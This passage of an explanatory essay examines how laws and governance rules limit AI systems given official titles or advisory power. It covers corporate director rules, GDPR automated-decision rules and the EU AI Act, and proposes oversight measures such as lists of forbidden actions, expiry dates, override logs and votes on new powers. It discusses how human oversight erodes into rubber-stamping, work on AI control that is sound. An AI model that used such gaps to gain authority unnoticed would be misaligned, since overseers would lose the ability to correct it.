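Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* goes further. It would bar an Ohio company from making a robot its chief executive, as the rum maker Dictador did with Mika, but the company could still call the robot an "adviser" and follow its advice just as closely. A less noticed clause would matter more, because it would require owners to oversee any AI whose outputs could affect people's welfare, property or safety. Failing to do so could count as negligence, whether or not the AI had a title. Maynard paired his Oklahoma bill with another that would also have required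 human oversight, in this case of high-risk decisions by state agencies, according to Oklahoma House of Representatives' *Maynard AI Safeguards Pass First Committee* (2026).

Such laws might discourage activities they don't forbid. The Regulatory Review compares them to a 1996 ban on using federal health funds to promote gun control. The ban didn't cover research on gun violence, but funding for that research fell by 96%. The comparison works better for research on AI consciousness, the article's subject, than for delegation. Gun researchers depended on federal money, whereas a company that lets software decide usually saves money.

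### Can a board simply agree with its AI?

Delaware, the legal home of most of the largest American companies, requires every director to be a "natural person", as Kazakhstan does. Britain requires only one human director per company, and the others can be companies. Parliament passed a stricter rule in 2015, but ministers hadn't brought it into force ten years later. Software can't be a British director because it isn't a legal person, but a company that does whatever its software recommends could be.

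These rules prevent an AI from casting a vote that counts. A board can still invite an AI to listen and comment, as International Holding Company does in Abu Dhabi, and the directors can agree with it every time.

British directors also have a legal duty to exercise independent judgement. They may take advice but may not treat it as an order. Deep Knowledge Ventures reportedly agreed never to make an investment that its AI, VITAL, didn't support. A British board that did the same would risk breaching this duty. However, directors don't breach it if they act in a way that the company's constitution authorises, so shareholders might be able to permit the AI's veto by writing it into the constitution.

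In 1985 Delaware's Supreme Court found the directors of Trans Union grossly negligent for approving the sale of the company in about two hours. They had relied on a 20-minute talk by the chief executive and hadn't read the agreement. A board that approved a merger based on one slide from an AI might look just as careless. But in 1986 Delaware allowed companies to shield directors from paying damages for carelessness, and most large companies have done so. Shareholders who want damages now usually have to prove something worse, such as bad faith.

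Suppose a board accepts all 200 recommendations its AI makes in a year, and the meeting records show ten minutes of discussion on each. A court would struggle to tell whether the directors were persuaded by the recommendations or had stopped evaluating them.

The British idea of a "shadow director" comes closer to addressing this. A shadow director is a person, other than a professional adviser, whose instructions the directors usually follow, and who can be subject to directors' duties. An AI isn't a person, but a court might treat the executive who writes its instructions as a shadow director if that executive effectively controlled what the AI recommended and the directors always complied. If nobody controlled the recommendations, the rule wouldn't apply to anyone.

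### When does advice count as a decision?

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. It covers simple formulas as well as AI, so it would apply to a European version of Robodebt. An agency can't avoid it by having a clerk click "approve" on every file. According to guidance from European data protection authorities, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the result.

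In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice applied this to advice. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave it her credit score. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied the score and that the lender had made the decision. The court ruled that calculating the score was an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. So under EU law, advice that people nearly always follow can count as a decision.

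This protection has large gaps. The rule allows an automated decision if the person consents, if a contract makes it necessary, or if a national law authorises it and includes safeguards. A parliament can therefore pass a law that lets software decide. The rule also protects only people, so a construction firm couldn't use it to challenge an AI that rejected its bid. Britain kept the rule when it left the EU, but in 2025 relaxed it for most decisions that don't rely on sensitive data such as health records.

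The EU's AI Act is meant to make human oversight possible in practice for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as deciding who qualifies for welfare benefits. The people who oversee such a system must be able to understand its limits, override it and stop it, and providers must help them stay aware of automation bias. These requirements were due to apply from August 2026, but that year EU lawmakers agreed to postpone them until December 2027, and until August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

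The Act's list of high-risk uses doesn't mention public tenders or company boards, so an AI like Diella or SKAI could fall outside it. Robodebt's averaging would probably fall outside the Act altogether, because the Act doesn't cover programs that only apply rules written by people. Where the Act does apply, it requires that someone be able to overrule the system, so an official who accepts every recommendation might still comply, provided the official has the training, time and authority to refuse.

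### Could better rules stop a title from growing unnoticed?

Four proposals would attach limits to the grant itself. Each would interrupt a different route from a title to real power.

#### A written list of what the system may not do

A government could publish a list of forbidden actions on the day it appoints an AI. Albania's list might bar Diella from disqualifying bidders, setting price limits or releasing payments. Such a list would help stop an AI from gradually gaining authority through vague wording, as when a clerk sends it a ballot because its title is "member". It would also have forced Rama to explain whether Diella's new "supervision" of tenders included any forbidden action.

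The drawbacks are that somebody has to keep the list up to date and that officials may assume anything not on it is allowed. The software's permissions should also match the list. If Diella isn't allowed to release payments, it shouldn't have a login that can release them.

#### An expiry date

An expiry date would counteract a ratchet, because the power would end unless its supporters won a decision to renew it. In the two-rate model described earlier, an expiry date would cancel the ratchet's effect if it made taking a power back as likely as it was before the ratchet.

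The Regulatory Review proposes that laws against AI personhood expire unless legislators renew them, and points to the PATRIOT Act, which Congress passed after the attacks of September 2001. Expiry dates might not end these laws, though. The PATRIOT Act set them for 16 surveillance provisions, but Congress made 14 of those permanent in 2006 and kept renewing the other two until they lapsed in 2020.

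Expiry dates also cost money, because suppliers will charge more for a contract that could end in three years and the office has to keep enough trained staff to take over the work. Without those staff, the office couldn't realistically let the power expire.

#### A public log of recommendations and overrides

A log of an AI adviser's recommendations and officials' changes to them would show whether the adviser was gaining real authority without any change in its formal powers. If officials changed 50 of 1,000 rankings in the first year and five in the third, somebody could investigate why. The log would also make it harder for a minister's aides to steer large contracts and attribute the decisions to the AI, especially if the log included the AI's discarded answers.

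The EU's AI Act already requires high-risk systems to keep logs, though not public ones. The expert group that rejected electronic personhood also proposed that an operator who fails to keep a log, or to give reasonable access to it, should have to disprove the victim's claim (CR-online, *Expert Group on Liability + New Techn*, 2019). This would give companies a reason to keep good records even without inspections.

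A badly designed log could increase deference to the AI. If officials have to write a paragraph each time they overrule the system, but only click a button to agree, busy officials will agree more often. The government could reduce this by asking for reasons in a random sample of all cases, including those where the official agreed. It would also have to delay or black out entries that contain trade secrets or personal data, which takes staff time and gives officials a chance to hide embarrassing entries.

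#### A separate vote for each new power

A parliament or board could require a vote whenever an AI gains a power. This would interrupt the gradual transfer of authority, because members who wouldn't object to any single upgrade would at least have to notice the one that let software approve applications without a signature.

Requiring a separate vote on the next step wouldn't stop the first step from making it cheaper. In Volokh's example of street cameras, face recognition wins even in a separate vote. A limit that was expensive to reverse, such as cameras that can't support face recognition, would have better protected the voters who wanted only simple cameras.

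Votes also take time. An agency might update its software 30 times a year, and members who had to vote on every update would soon approve them with little scrutiny, much as users of Claude Code approved nearly every request. It would make more sense to vote only when an output starts to take effect without a person's approval, or when the system gains access to money.

### Why not ban the titles?

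A ban on AI titles would be easy to adopt and might do some good. Sponsors would find it harder to present their own preferences as the advice of an independent minister, and the public would be less likely to think that a machine was in charge when it wasn't. But a ban would not have prevented Robodebt or MiDAS, and companies could use the same systems without announcing them, making the systems harder for journalists to track. After critics made Lattice drop its employee records for AI, banks still gave AI agents their own logins.

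There is also a case for giving AI systems authority gradually, because an advisory trial can reveal failures before they hurt anyone. Michigan's MiDAS system was wrong so often that careful investigators checking just 20 of its automatic fraud findings before anyone was punished would probably have found about 17 mistakes. A ban on AI advisers would rule out such trials and might leave governments to choose between using no AI and launching a system untested.

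The trial has to keep the AI's answer hidden until the official has made a decision. Otherwise the official may copy it, and their agreement will look like evidence that the AI is accurate. An Albanian trial could have Diella score 500 tenders in secret while officials scored them as usual. Independent experts could then examine the cases where the scores differed most, since the officials might be the ones who were wrong.

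Small trials often miss rare failures. If an AI makes a disastrous mistake in one tender out of 1,000, a trial of 500 tenders has only about a 39% chance of including such a mistake. Bidders also have no reason to manipulate an AI that decides nothing, so they may start tailoring their bids to it only once its scores count. The agency would therefore need people to keep independently scoring a random sample of tenders after it gave the AI real power.
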